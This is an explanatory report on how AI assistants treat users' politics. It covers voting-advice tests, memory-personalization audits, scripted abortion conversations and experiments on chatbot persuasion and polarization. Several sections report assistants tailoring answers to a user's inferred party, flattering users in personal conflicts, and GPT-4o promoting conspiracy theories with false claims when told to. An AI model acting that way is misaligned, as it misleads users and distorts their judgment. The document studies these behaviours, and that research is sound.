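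In October 2026, the research studio Convovo found a much sharper divide when it asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races, demanding a single name and repeating each question three times. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when the models picked a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat about 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican about 92% of the time. Those percentages exclude refusals, which made up 313 of GPT's 1,437 answers and 375 of Grok's. Across all answers, GPT recommended a Democrat 75% of the time and Grok a Republican 66% of the time.

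Grok could therefore offer liberal arguments on many issues and still recommend Republicans, although the two tests used different versions of it. The preference also depended on the set-up. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. We can't tell whether the missing search or the added names caused the refusals. The test also used the models through the interface that developers use to build products. The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question.

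Even if these differences reached ordinary users, few would choose between the two assistants on political grounds. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* estimates that 70% to 85% of people who asked about the parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT. Evertune is a marketing company, but its estimate is consistent with the small share of conversations that concern politics. Someone who picks an assistant for homework or spreadsheets will probably use the same one to ask about a candidate.

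Partisan feelings about the companies do not match the slant of their products either. In a poll reported by Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a 1-point gap in 2024. Yet OpenAI's model gave the most left-leaning answers in the Post's test. A Democrat who leaves ChatGPT because of OpenAI's politics may end up with an assistant that agrees with them less.

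People show some signs of sorting by party when the choice of assistant is easy and visible. Preliminary research cited by He and colleagues looked at X, Musk's social network, where people can ask either Grok or a rival, Perplexity, to check a post. Republicans tended to pick Grok. Both bots reply in the same place, and asking one takes no more effort than asking the other, so choosing between them is more like changing channels than adopting a new assistant.

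### Choosing the question

A newspaper reader who wants agreement must find a newspaper that agrees with them, but an assistant's user can stay with the same product and change the question. A user who asks "Why does rent control make housing shortages worse?" instead of "What are the arguments for and against rent control?" is asking for one side rather than both. An assistant can answer the one-sided question accurately without mentioning any benefits. This doesn't require sycophancy, because the assistant is only answering the question.

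This kind of selection could divide the users of a neutral assistant. Suppose the assistant gives equal numbers of arguments for each side when a question is open, but nine out of ten for the user's side when the question is leading. If a fifth of each camp's questions are leading, 58% of the arguments each camp reads will favour its own side (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90). Arguments in favour of a policy would then make up 58% of what its supporters read and 42% of what its opponents read, a gap of 16 points. A study of which assistants people use would not detect this gap.

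*In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* reports three online studies of whether people seek information that agrees with their views when they talk to ChatGPT. In the first, two groups of just over 500 people wrote prompts on political topics. The study found limited evidence that they asked for agreeable information and no evidence that they avoided opposing information. In the second, 970 people read replies that supported their view, opposed it or gave both sides. They found opposing replies the least credible and were more likely to seek agreeable information after reading one. In the third, 495 people saw previews of arguments and picked more of those that matched their views.

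People were therefore more selective when they could see which side an argument was on than when they faced an empty text box. This fits the bot experiment, in which the names of news outlets revealed each bot's politics. It also supports the distinction Holbert, Garrett and Gleason drew between liking agreeable material and avoiding the rest. But if an unwelcome answer makes people look for a friendlier one, selection may occur mainly after the first prompt, in follow-up questions that take only a few seconds to type.

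Conversations collected from ordinary use don't settle how common this is. Few of the political messages in Zu's study expressed an opinion, but a leading question can look like a simple request for information. To count leading questions, researchers would have to examine the assumptions in their wording.

Some users state their preferences openly. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat choosing among 61 candidates for governor, who uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. This is also selection, but it is hard to object to, because a voter who wants a candidate who shares his values has to tell the assistant what those values are. The risk is that he learns little about the candidates the assistant leaves out.

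What a user says can outweigh a model's own leaning. *LLMs as voting advice machines* describes a test in which models received voting questions from invented voters who sympathised with either the Democrats or the Republicans. The models never recommended the other party. GPT-5.2 recommended each party in 16.7% of its answers and refused in the rest. When Convovo asked a later GPT model a question that said nothing about the voter, the model picked Democrats almost every time it named a major-party candidate. A Republican could therefore get Republican advice from a model that otherwise favours Democrats. The models refused most often, in more than 80% of cases, when voters said they agreed with a party's goals but disliked its methods. These voters may have needed advice more than loyal partisans did.

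## Does the same question get a different answer? ChatGPT's memory in the 2026 midterms

An assistant with memory may agree with users without being asked, because of remarks they made weeks earlier about something else. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, Princeton researchers tested this in real ChatGPT accounts and found that memory moved answers slightly toward the user's party. Audits with scripted users have found much larger differences, mostly when the user had just stated an opinion on the same subject.

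### Selection the user cannot see

In Iyengar and Hahn's experiment, people could see whether a story came from Fox News or CNN before they chose it. An assistant that adapts to its user carries no such label, and usually nobody else sees the answer. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that a user who gets a balanced answer cannot know that someone else got a partisan one, because the difference appears only when someone compares conversations.

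Users may not know what the assistant has stored about them either. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports that ChatGPT created 96% of the memory entries in its sample without a detectable request from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 95% of 7,051 updates, and contrasts it with OpenAI's assurance that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". That assurance is true in that users can delete memories or turn the feature off, but this does little for people who don't realise that ChatGPT has stored a casual remark.

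ChatGPT's memory of a user is hard for researchers to reproduce. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, opened new ChatGPT accounts and tried to give one the views of a typical Democratic voter and another those of a typical Republican. They first repeated each persona's opinions up to ten times, but ChatGPT stored nothing. When they discussed abortion with it as the Democrat, it saved the opinion after eight messages, then saved opinions on gun control and diversity programmes after one message each. It saved nothing from eleven messages supporting gun rights sent from the Republican account. The two personas eventually got different answers to unrelated questions, with more about the economy for the Republican and more about democracy for the Democrat. But one account per persona is too few to show how large or common such differences are.

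### Four answers to one question

The Princeton group, the Algorithms+Elections Project, avoided this problem by using accounts that already had a history. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The researchers asked participants for their party and voting plans but did not pass the answers on to ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent a set of questions through their own accounts. Some questions asked where the Senate candidates stood on an issue, how tariffs had affected the country or what had happened at a local Trump rally. Others named a priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for.

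The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, then rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each model received all four answers together, in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

The researchers had to ask each question more than once in each setting because ChatGPT answers differently each time, and some answers favour one party more than others do. For example, the answers to one question might score −1 and 0 with memory off, and 1 and 2 with memory on. Pairing each memory-off answer with each memory-on answer gives gaps of 2, 3, 1 and 2 points, an average of 2. But the two answers within each setting also differ by 1 point, which must be chance. Subtracting that point leaves an extra gap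 of 1 point. With only one answer in each setting, the researchers could not have separated out chance and might have attributed the whole gap to memory.

In the preliminary results, the extra gap averaged 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and here it was about 0.8 points. If memory had no effect, chance would produce an average gap this large less than one time in 1,000. The gap was largest for questions about news.

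The extra gap shows that memory changed the slant of answers, but doesn't show in which direction. The researchers also measured direction, and found that turning memory on moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward each participant's party. The evidence for this is weaker, since chance alone would produce such a result up to one time in 20.

The project describes personalized answers as containing more partisan slant, but its gap measures how far apart the answers are, not how far each is from neutral. An answer can move toward the user's party and become more balanced. In one published example, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. The answer scored −1.5 (leaning Democratic) with memory off and 0 (neutral) with it on. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer scored 0 with memory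 off, but with memory on it recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3.

The judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. A GPT model named candidates far more often in Convovo's test, which required it to give a single name. In the Princeton audit, the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, because their sources and tone did not change substantially. The Algorithms+Elections Project reported that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

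### How much is a tenth of a standard deviation?

A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points on the judges' scale, which hardly anyone could notice in a single answer. The average would shift by the same amount if one answer in 12 moved a full point toward the user's party and the other 11 didn't change. If slant scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer with memory would be friendlier to the user's party than a randomly chosen answer without it about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if memory had no effect.

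Chance variation averages out over many answers, while a consistent shift remains. After 100 unrelated questions, chance would typically move a user's average slant by 0.10 standard deviations, as much as memory does. Chance therefore matters much more than memory for someone who asks five questions before an election. But over a year of discussing the news with ChatGPT every day, a user would get answers that lean slightly but reliably their way. Across millions of users, chance nearly disappears, so Democrats and Republicans would, on average, read slightly different accounts of the same race.

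Individual users may also differ widely from the average. Researchers at Penn State found that models became most agreeable when they had a short stored profile of the user, and mirrored users' political views more when they could infer those views accurately. Only about 4% of the conversations in Zu's study touched on politics, so many of the Princeton participants' accounts may have contained few clues to their party. ChatGPT's answers to them would then have changed little, while its answers to people who often discuss politics with it may have shifted by much more than 0.08 points.

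### Six assistants on abortion

Timoneda tested how six AI systems answer users who make their politics unmistakable. In each of 7,500 scripted conversations, the user revealed a randomly assigned view over several messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The rest of the script stayed the same, so a consistent difference between the answers had to come from the user's view. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a comparison with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza.

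Two AI judges scored the abortion answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The scores below cover only answers that took a position, and run from the user group with the lowest average to the group with the highest.

| System | Answers that took no position | Average scores across user groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
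| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Few answers, mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | No answers |

GPT answered almost everyone, telling strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offering strongly conservative users a compromise. Grok's answers to strong conservatives matched their views, but its answers to liberals were near the middle or slightly restrictive. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else.

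Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it openly declines to take a side or describes both sides without endorsing either. Audits typically score such answers at the midpoint, which can make very different assistants look alike. If one assistant refuses everyone, and another gives liberals answers that score 8 and conservatives answers that score 2, both average 5. Audits that left refusals out would not show that Claude answered one group of users far more often than the rest.

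"Refusal" is a harsh word for some of these replies, since a fair summary of both sides is close to what people preferred in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. But an assistant that declines the direct question may already have taken sides earlier in the conversation. As users explained their views on abortion, replies from DeepSeek and Mistral leaned increasingly toward those views. By the user's last statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, although it later declined most of the direct questions.

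Frequent refusals also make the scores in the table less certain, because only a minority of conversations produced a score. Timoneda tested how much the missing answers could change the results by giving each one the score that would most weaken the pattern. On abortion, only GPT's movement toward the user held up under this very demanding test.

### Where assistants hold firm

All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave almost the same answers to strong sceptics as to people who accepted the science, with a difference of less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Gemma also kept to the scientific consensus when it took a position, but it took one in only 52% to 58% of its answers to sceptics.

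Grok was the exception, with answers averaging 9.64 for users who had revealed nothing about themselves and 6.78 for strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics attributed climate change to people but played down its seriousness. In the two groups of sceptics, 22% and 31% of answers supported the sceptic's position outright.

Every system adapted to the user's opinion about pineapple on pizza, including Gemma, which had refused every question on abortion. Timoneda concludes that the systems' restraint on politics is a policy, because they are clearly able to adapt. Training can produce such a policy without anyone writing it down or planning how to treat each group of users.

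How a model responds to a user's politics can also change between versions. Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 in July. When Grok 3 took a position, it moved toward the user's side for both liberals and conservatives, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 gave liberals answers between 3.9 and 4.7 but still moved toward conservatives, averaging 3.58 for moderates and 0.83 for strong conservatives. With refusals scored as 5, the overall averages were 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, so a conventional audit would have found little change. Researchers can no longer query Grok 3, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the earlier conversations. It doesn't show whether xAI intended the change.

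### When the user argues back

Timoneda's users asked for the assistant's opinion without arguing for their own side. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to play five political characters, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive. The characters debated immigration, election integrity and vaccines with Grok and with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. Each tried to persuade the chatbot and ended the conversation when it judged that it had succeeded or never would. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved toward the character's view in 60% to 90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to different characters.

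The 60% to 90% figure is hard to interpret, partly because the character decided whether it had won. Some of the positions were also mild. The mainstream conservative held that elections should be secure and trusted by both parties, and the mainstream liberal held that American elections were secure, so a chatbot could agree with both without contradicting itself.

The factual questions at the end of each session are better evidence, because every character asked them in the same words. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave a clear "no" to the most conservative character in about 60% to 70% of cases, compared with more than 85% for the centrist and liberal ones. When it didn't give a clear "no", it typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before explaining that investigations had found no evidence. Its answers about the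 main cause of global warming and whether vaccines do more harm than good hardly varied. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt where a question leaves room to hedge, which is consistent with the firm answers most systems gave Timoneda on climate change.

The chatbots also tailored advice unrelated to politics. ChatGPT recommended health-food and vegan restaurants to the progressive much more often than to anyone else, which suggests it drew on stereotypes about liberals as well as what the character had told it.

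### Why the audits find effects of such different sizes

GPT's average answer on abortion varied by 3.6 points on a 10-point scale, while memory changed ChatGPT's election answers by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The scales and models differ, but what users had said and asked probably matters more. Timoneda's users had stated a view on abortion a few messages before asking for an opinion on it. The Princeton participants mostly asked for information about candidates and events, and ChatGPT could use only what they had happened to mention in the past.

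Scripted users also make their politics easier to detect than most people do, so Bisbee and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on what happens in ordinary use. Timoneda reached the commercial models through the developer interface, which bypasses the memory and some of the instructions in consumer apps. The scripted audits therefore show what assistants do when a user's politics are obvious, and the Princeton audit is a better guide to an ordinary account.

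Even so, the Princeton participants were not typical users. They volunteered to install software that recorded ChatGPT's answers, lived in five competitive states and sent questions that political scientists had written. In ordinary use, a partisan might phrase the question one-sidedly, and the effects of wording and memory could add up. Comparing answers with memory on and off may also miss some personalization, because ChatGPT can often still see the user's name and approximate location when memory is off.

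All three audits used AI models to judge some or all of the answers. Timoneda compared the judges with a human coder on 700 classifications and found that 78% of scores were within one point of each other. A one-point error is large compared with the Princeton shift, but random errors should mostly cancel out across many answers. A consistent error would be more serious. For example, an answer that mentions the user's job shows that memory was used, and a judge might score its personal tone as slant.

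None of the audits measured whether the answers changed anyone's opinion, so they cannot show whether agreeable answers strengthen existing views. The Princeton team also did not follow users over months to see whether the slant grew. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers on an MIT project studying chatbots and elections thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias. Adam Berinsky, one of the project's leaders, still said voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

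### When should an answer depend on the user?

A voter who says they care most about drug prices should get an answer about drug prices. Robert Siebelink, the Californian who gave Claude his ballot and his values, wanted this kind of tailoring. The Princeton questions requesting voting advice also included a priority in both settings, so the slant that memory added came on top of the tailoring the voter had requested.

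One way to judge what memory adds to an answer is to compare users who have the same priority but belong to different parties. A Democrat and a Republican in Ohio who both care most about drug prices should read the same account of the candidates' records on drug prices. If ChatGPT has stored that one of them is a nurse, it might usefully mention hospital funding as well. There is much less reason for it to make a candidate's record look better because earlier chats suggest that the user belongs to that candidate's party. The answer to whether many illegal immigrants voted in 2020 should not depend on the user at all.

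Voters can also legitimately choose to use party as a guide. When a voter writes "I'm a Democrat, so which of these candidates fits my views?", the assistant can respond to that openly. Inferring the party from old conversations is different, because the voter may not know about the inference and so have no chance to correct it. Timoneda notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's main public statements on political neutrality do not explain how their models should treat a user whose politics they have inferred.

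Users who suspect that memory influenced an answer can turn memory off and ask again. But if the second answer is different, they won't know whether memory or chance caused the difference unless they ask several times with memory on and several times with it off, as the Princeton team did.

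## Do assistants strengthen what people already believe?

ChatGPT's answers can lean slightly toward a user's party, but that matters only if it changes what the user thinks. In experiments, people's views become more extreme when a chatbot agrees with them and usually weaken, even among committed believers, when it argues against them. The older research attributed reinforcement mainly to the audience and would not have predicted that counterarguments would weaken people's views.

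### Motivated reasoning and the case against it

Klapper believed that people interpret messages to fit what they already think. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. People who want a conclusion to be true judge the evidence against it more harshly than the evidence for it. If this tendency is strong enough, even a balanced answer from an assistant will strengthen a partisan's view, because they will accept the half they agree with and find fault with the rest.

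*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, is the classic demonstration. In it, 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against it, read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they do not. Students on each side found the study that supported them more convincing, and afterwards reported that their original view had grown stronger.

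Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) found similar habits in students reading arguments about gun control and affirmative action, despite asking the students to be even-handed. The students tended to pick sources they expected to agree with, and they spent longer on opposing arguments, mostly thinking of objections. Views became more extreme mainly among students who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly about the issue.

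The death-penalty experiment had two weaknesses. Lord and his colleagues asked students how their views had changed instead of comparing ratings from before and after. They also gave every student both studies, so they could not measure the effect of either one alone. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran experiments that randomly assigned the evidence, including one on the death penalty, and found no sign that contrary evidence hardened people's views.

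In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), Coppock reached the same conclusion from a larger set of randomised experiments. People on both sides usually move a little in the direction of the evidence, and by similar amounts. An argument for a policy therefore leaves the two camps about as far apart as before, but it doesn't make opponents more opposed. Coppock accepts that people dislike opposing arguments and rate them poorly, but he argues that such arguments can still change their views.

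### Arguing with conspiracy believers

Conspiracy theories are a hard test for Coppock's view because psychologists had often attributed belief in them to a need for control, certainty or uniqueness, which facts would not satisfy. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. They then randomly assigned participants either to three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to rebut that evidence, or to a chat about a neutral topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

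In the first experiment, the rebuttal lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral chat did, on a 100-point scale. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief fell by about 20% from its starting level and did not rebound significantly after ten days or two months. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who received the rebuttal ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of those who had the neutral chat. Belief also fell among people who said the theory was extremely important to their understanding of the world, but by less, about 6 points.

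The persistence is unusual, since most of the effect on candidate preference in the 2024 election experiment had disappeared after six weeks. One possible reason is that voters hear new arguments every day during a presidential campaign, while few people regularly hear new evidence about the moon landing.

These figures come from the original paper, whose inconsistencies led the journal to issue an expression of concern. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, which reduce the main sample from 2,190 to 2,044 but still show a lasting 20% fall. Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

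The method also works on beliefs tied to party and prejudice. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Their confidence in those claims fell. It fell most among the strongest election deniers, who should have resisted most by Taber and Lodge's account, though their confidence also had the most room to fall. Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* describes an experiment with 1,224 believers in such theories. A conversation with Claude reduced their belief, and those who had viewed Jews unfavourably came to view them somewhat more favourably.

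An average can hide people who moved the other way. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on transcripts from the 2024 study in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. The most invested believers often resisted the chatbot. Some treated it as gullible, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". Wardle and colleagues warn that such people may leave with stronger beliefs. This is possible for some individuals, although Costello, Pennycook and Rand found no subgroup whose belief rose on average. Belief ratings can't identify these individuals, because people's answers also vary by chance.

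### The same method in reverse

If a chatbot can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory with facts, it might also strengthen that belief with false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

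| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the chatbot shifted people's beliefs about equally far in either direction. Arguing for the truth was more effective only at producing large changes. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory shifted by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

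OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where researchers told it to. Asking the model to be accurate cut the share of clearly false claims from 23% to 6%. It also removed about two-thirds of the persuasive effect of arguments for conspiracy theories, while arguments against them remained nearly as persuasive. GPT-5.2, a later model, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

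People did not seem to notice when the chatbot was misleading them. They thought the chatbot arguing for the theory had better arguments and was less adversarial than the one arguing against it, and they judged it no more biased. A correction afterwards lowered their belief to below its starting level, but the researchers gave it in the same session, and someone misled at home would probably not get one.

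These people began near the middle of the scale, so the experiment shows how someone unsure can acquire a belief, rather than how a believer becomes more certain. Klapper also expected media to influence people who had no settled view.

### Assistants that agree

Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues (2025) tested reinforcement directly in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots, some instructed to validate their views and others to challenge them. A short conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and increased their certainty, by a few points on a 100-point scale. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect. When participants could choose, they preferred the agreeable chatbots.

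Rathje and colleagues also found that a sycophantic chatbot's one-sided choice of facts explained why views became more extreme, while its validation of the user mainly explained why people enjoyed the conversation. If a developer removed the validation, the assistant could therefore still harden opinions by presenting facts from only one side. An accurate answer to a leading question could also harden opinions in this way.

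Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. This supports the suspicion that when people call an AI answer neutral, they partly mean that they agree with it. But the challenging chatbots still moderated participants' views, as we would expect if people can be moved by arguments they dislike.

Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal disputes instead of politics in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a less flattering one. Those who talked with the flattering one rated themselves about 25%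 more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

They also trusted the flattering model more and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again. "Dependence" is a strong word for what people intended after one conversation, and the researchers did not track whether they came to rely on the model. But these reactions give developers who train on user ratings a reason to keep the flattery, even though it makes people worse at judging their own behaviour.

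Both studies compared chatbots that behaved very differently. Ordinary assistants vary less, so a typical conversation probably strengthens views less than these experiments suggest. The effect may be closer to the experimental results when a user has just stated an opinion, because audits found the most tailoring in that situation.

### Views on issues and feelings about opponents

Someone can become more moderate on gun control and still despise people who disagree about it. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, by Hruschka and Appel, measured the extremity of people's views separately from their hostility toward opponents, in two experiments with 1,035 Americans in early 2025. Participants rated their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy, and GPT-4o-mini then argued against each person's most extreme view. One version of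 the chatbot was blunt. The other also made counterarguments, but it acknowledged the person's points and asked questions. A comparison group had a pleasant chat about firefighters instead.

Compared with the chat about firefighters, the blunt chatbot and the listening one each moved people's views roughly 0.3 points closer to the centre, on a scale where 0 is the centre and 5 is either extreme. People who talked with the listening chatbot also became warmer toward those who disagreed with them, by 0.23 standard deviations more than the firefighter group and 0.55 more than people who talked with the blunt one. The blunt chatbot therefore seems to have left people colder toward their opponents than the firefighter chat did. Hruschka and Appel measured all this immediately afterwards, so the changes may not have lasted.

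In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk with a version of GPT-4.1 that spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. The researchers measured affective polarization as how much more warmly people felt toward their own party than toward the other. This difference averaged 47.5 points at the start.

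Compared with participants who met an agreeing chatbot from their own party, the gap between participants' feelings toward the two parties shrank by 5.3 points among those who met an agreeing chatbot from the other party, and by 3.1 points among those who met a disagreeing one from their own. The first group mainly became warmer toward the other party, while the second mainly became cooler toward their own. Both changes count as less polarization on this measure, though most people wouldn't call the second one reconciliation. These differences had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later.

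None of these conversations detectably changed people's own positions, which is hard to reconcile with the other experiments. If agreement makes views more extreme and disagreement moderates them, people who talked to a disagreeing chatbot should have ended up with less extreme views than those who talked to an agreeing one. Perhaps these chatbots, which spoke as partisans for at most four exchanges, offered less evidence than chatbots built to persuade. That explanation would fit Rathje's finding about one-sided facts, but Kim and colleagues did not test it.

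### Did ChatGPT divide Reddit?

All these experiments took place in surveys. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for similar effects in 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans use in Congress. They then measured how comments changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier.

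By this measure, comments by liberal users became more liberal and those by conservative users more conservative, each by 0.003 points. Because most comments score close to zero, Wang and colleagues calculate that a shift this small would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments from both groups also became slightly less hostile. The researchers attribute the partisan shift to sycophancy, because AI-assisted replies tended to echo the post they answered. They attribute the drop in hostility to the politeness of AI-written text, which they think other users may have copied.

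AI probably wrote too few comments to cause the first change. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli found in *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) that the AI-written share of comments in r/politics peaked at 1.28% in September 2023, six months after Wang's data end. They used a deliberately strict test and counted only long comments, so the true share may have been higher. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) puts the share across Reddit at 2.9% in February 2023, but the same detector had already flagged about 1.3% before ChatGPT existed, so the real increase was nearer 1.6 percentage points. For so few comments to move the average by 0.003, each would have to be about 0.19 points more partisan than the comment it replaced. Wang and colleagues print one comment that its author credited to ChatGPT, and it scores only 0.053.

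Wang and colleagues use a much looser definition, counting a comment as AI-assisted if an older detector ranked it among the 30% least likely to be human-written. That detector gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being human-written, even though three-quarters of the months in the study came before ChatGPT's release. Many of the "AI-assisted" comments must therefore have been written by people.

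The way the researchers classified commenters could also produce the apparent divide, even if ChatGPT had no effect. They labelled people liberal or conservative using comments from June to the start of December 2021, a period that includes the autumn of their comparison year. Someone whose comments usually average −0.010 might happen to average −0.013 that autumn. By winter they would be back at −0.010, apparently 0.003 points less liberal. A year later, their autumn and winter comments would both average −0.010. Subtracting the first year's change (0.003) from the second year's (zero) gives −0.003, so this person would seem to have become more liberal after ChatGPT arrived. Conservatives would seem to become more conservative for the same reason.

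This error should be largest among people who rarely comment, because an average of a few comments varies more by chance. Wang and colleagues found the largest shifts in that group and took them as a sign that infrequent commenters were using ChatGPT. When they reran the analysis as if the release had come six months earlier, infrequent commenters shifted in the opposite direction. The classification error would also explain this reversal, since the labelling period would then fall after the supposed release date in the comparison year instead of before it. Labelling authors by their comments from an earlier period would show how much of the divide is real.

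The fall in hostility doesn't have this problem, because the researchers did not use hostility to label anyone. But the autumn of 2022 included a midterm campaign, unlike the autumn of 2021, so tempers may have cooled after the vote whether or not anyone used ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues also caution that they measured posts, which may not reflect what people believed. The study is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT drove users further apart, and it cannot show that their opinions hardened.

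### What reinforcement depends on

The experiments with conspiracy believers suggest that Klapper and later psychologists put too much weight on how people interpret messages. When people receive relevant evidence against a belief, they usually shift their views toward the evidence. Newspapers and broadcasts may have reinforced opinions largely because the other side's case seldom reached the people it could have persuaded. The Fox News viewers whom researchers paid to watch CNN fit this account, since they accepted much of what they saw and then went back to Fox.

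A newspaper could reinforce a reader's views only if its articles agreed with them. An assistant can reinforce the views of people on opposite sides of the same question by giving each person facts that favour the view they have just expressed. With different training or instructions, it could moderate both sides' views. Knowing who the audience is is therefore no longer enough to predict whether its views will be reinforced, because the same person may become more certain after one conversation and less certain after another.

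Users still affect what they hear, partly because they can stop talking to an assistant that challenges them. They also influence how assistants behave. A company that trains its assistant on users' preferences may make it more likely to agree with everyone, including people who would rather hear the other side.

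## Can party leaders override what an assistant says?

Party leaders can probably weaken an assistant's influence on their supporters, but there is little evidence that they can cancel it. In an experiment in the winter of 2025–26, telling Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. Parties can also try to influence the assistant's answers by supplying web pages that it reads before it responds.

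### How cues work

Voters in Erie County talked about the 1940 campaign more often than they read about it or heard about it on the radio. Lazarsfeld suspected that many people got their political ideas from the media second-hand. He and Elihu Katz pursued this in *Personal Influence* (1955), a study of about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. Interviewers asked the women who had influenced their recent decisions about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. The women usually named people much like themselves, but who followed the subject more closely. Katz and Lazarsfeld described a two-step flow, in which ideas pass from the media to these "opinion leaders" and from them to people they know.

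Politicians can lead the opinions of people they never talk to. When a candidate's supporters share his view on a policy, they may have chosen him because of it, or adopted it because they already liked him. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz tested these explanations using surveys of the same people before and after an issue became prominent. He found that voters mostly chose the politician first and adopted the policy later. In 2000, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions, and supporters who learned of his position tended to adopt it.

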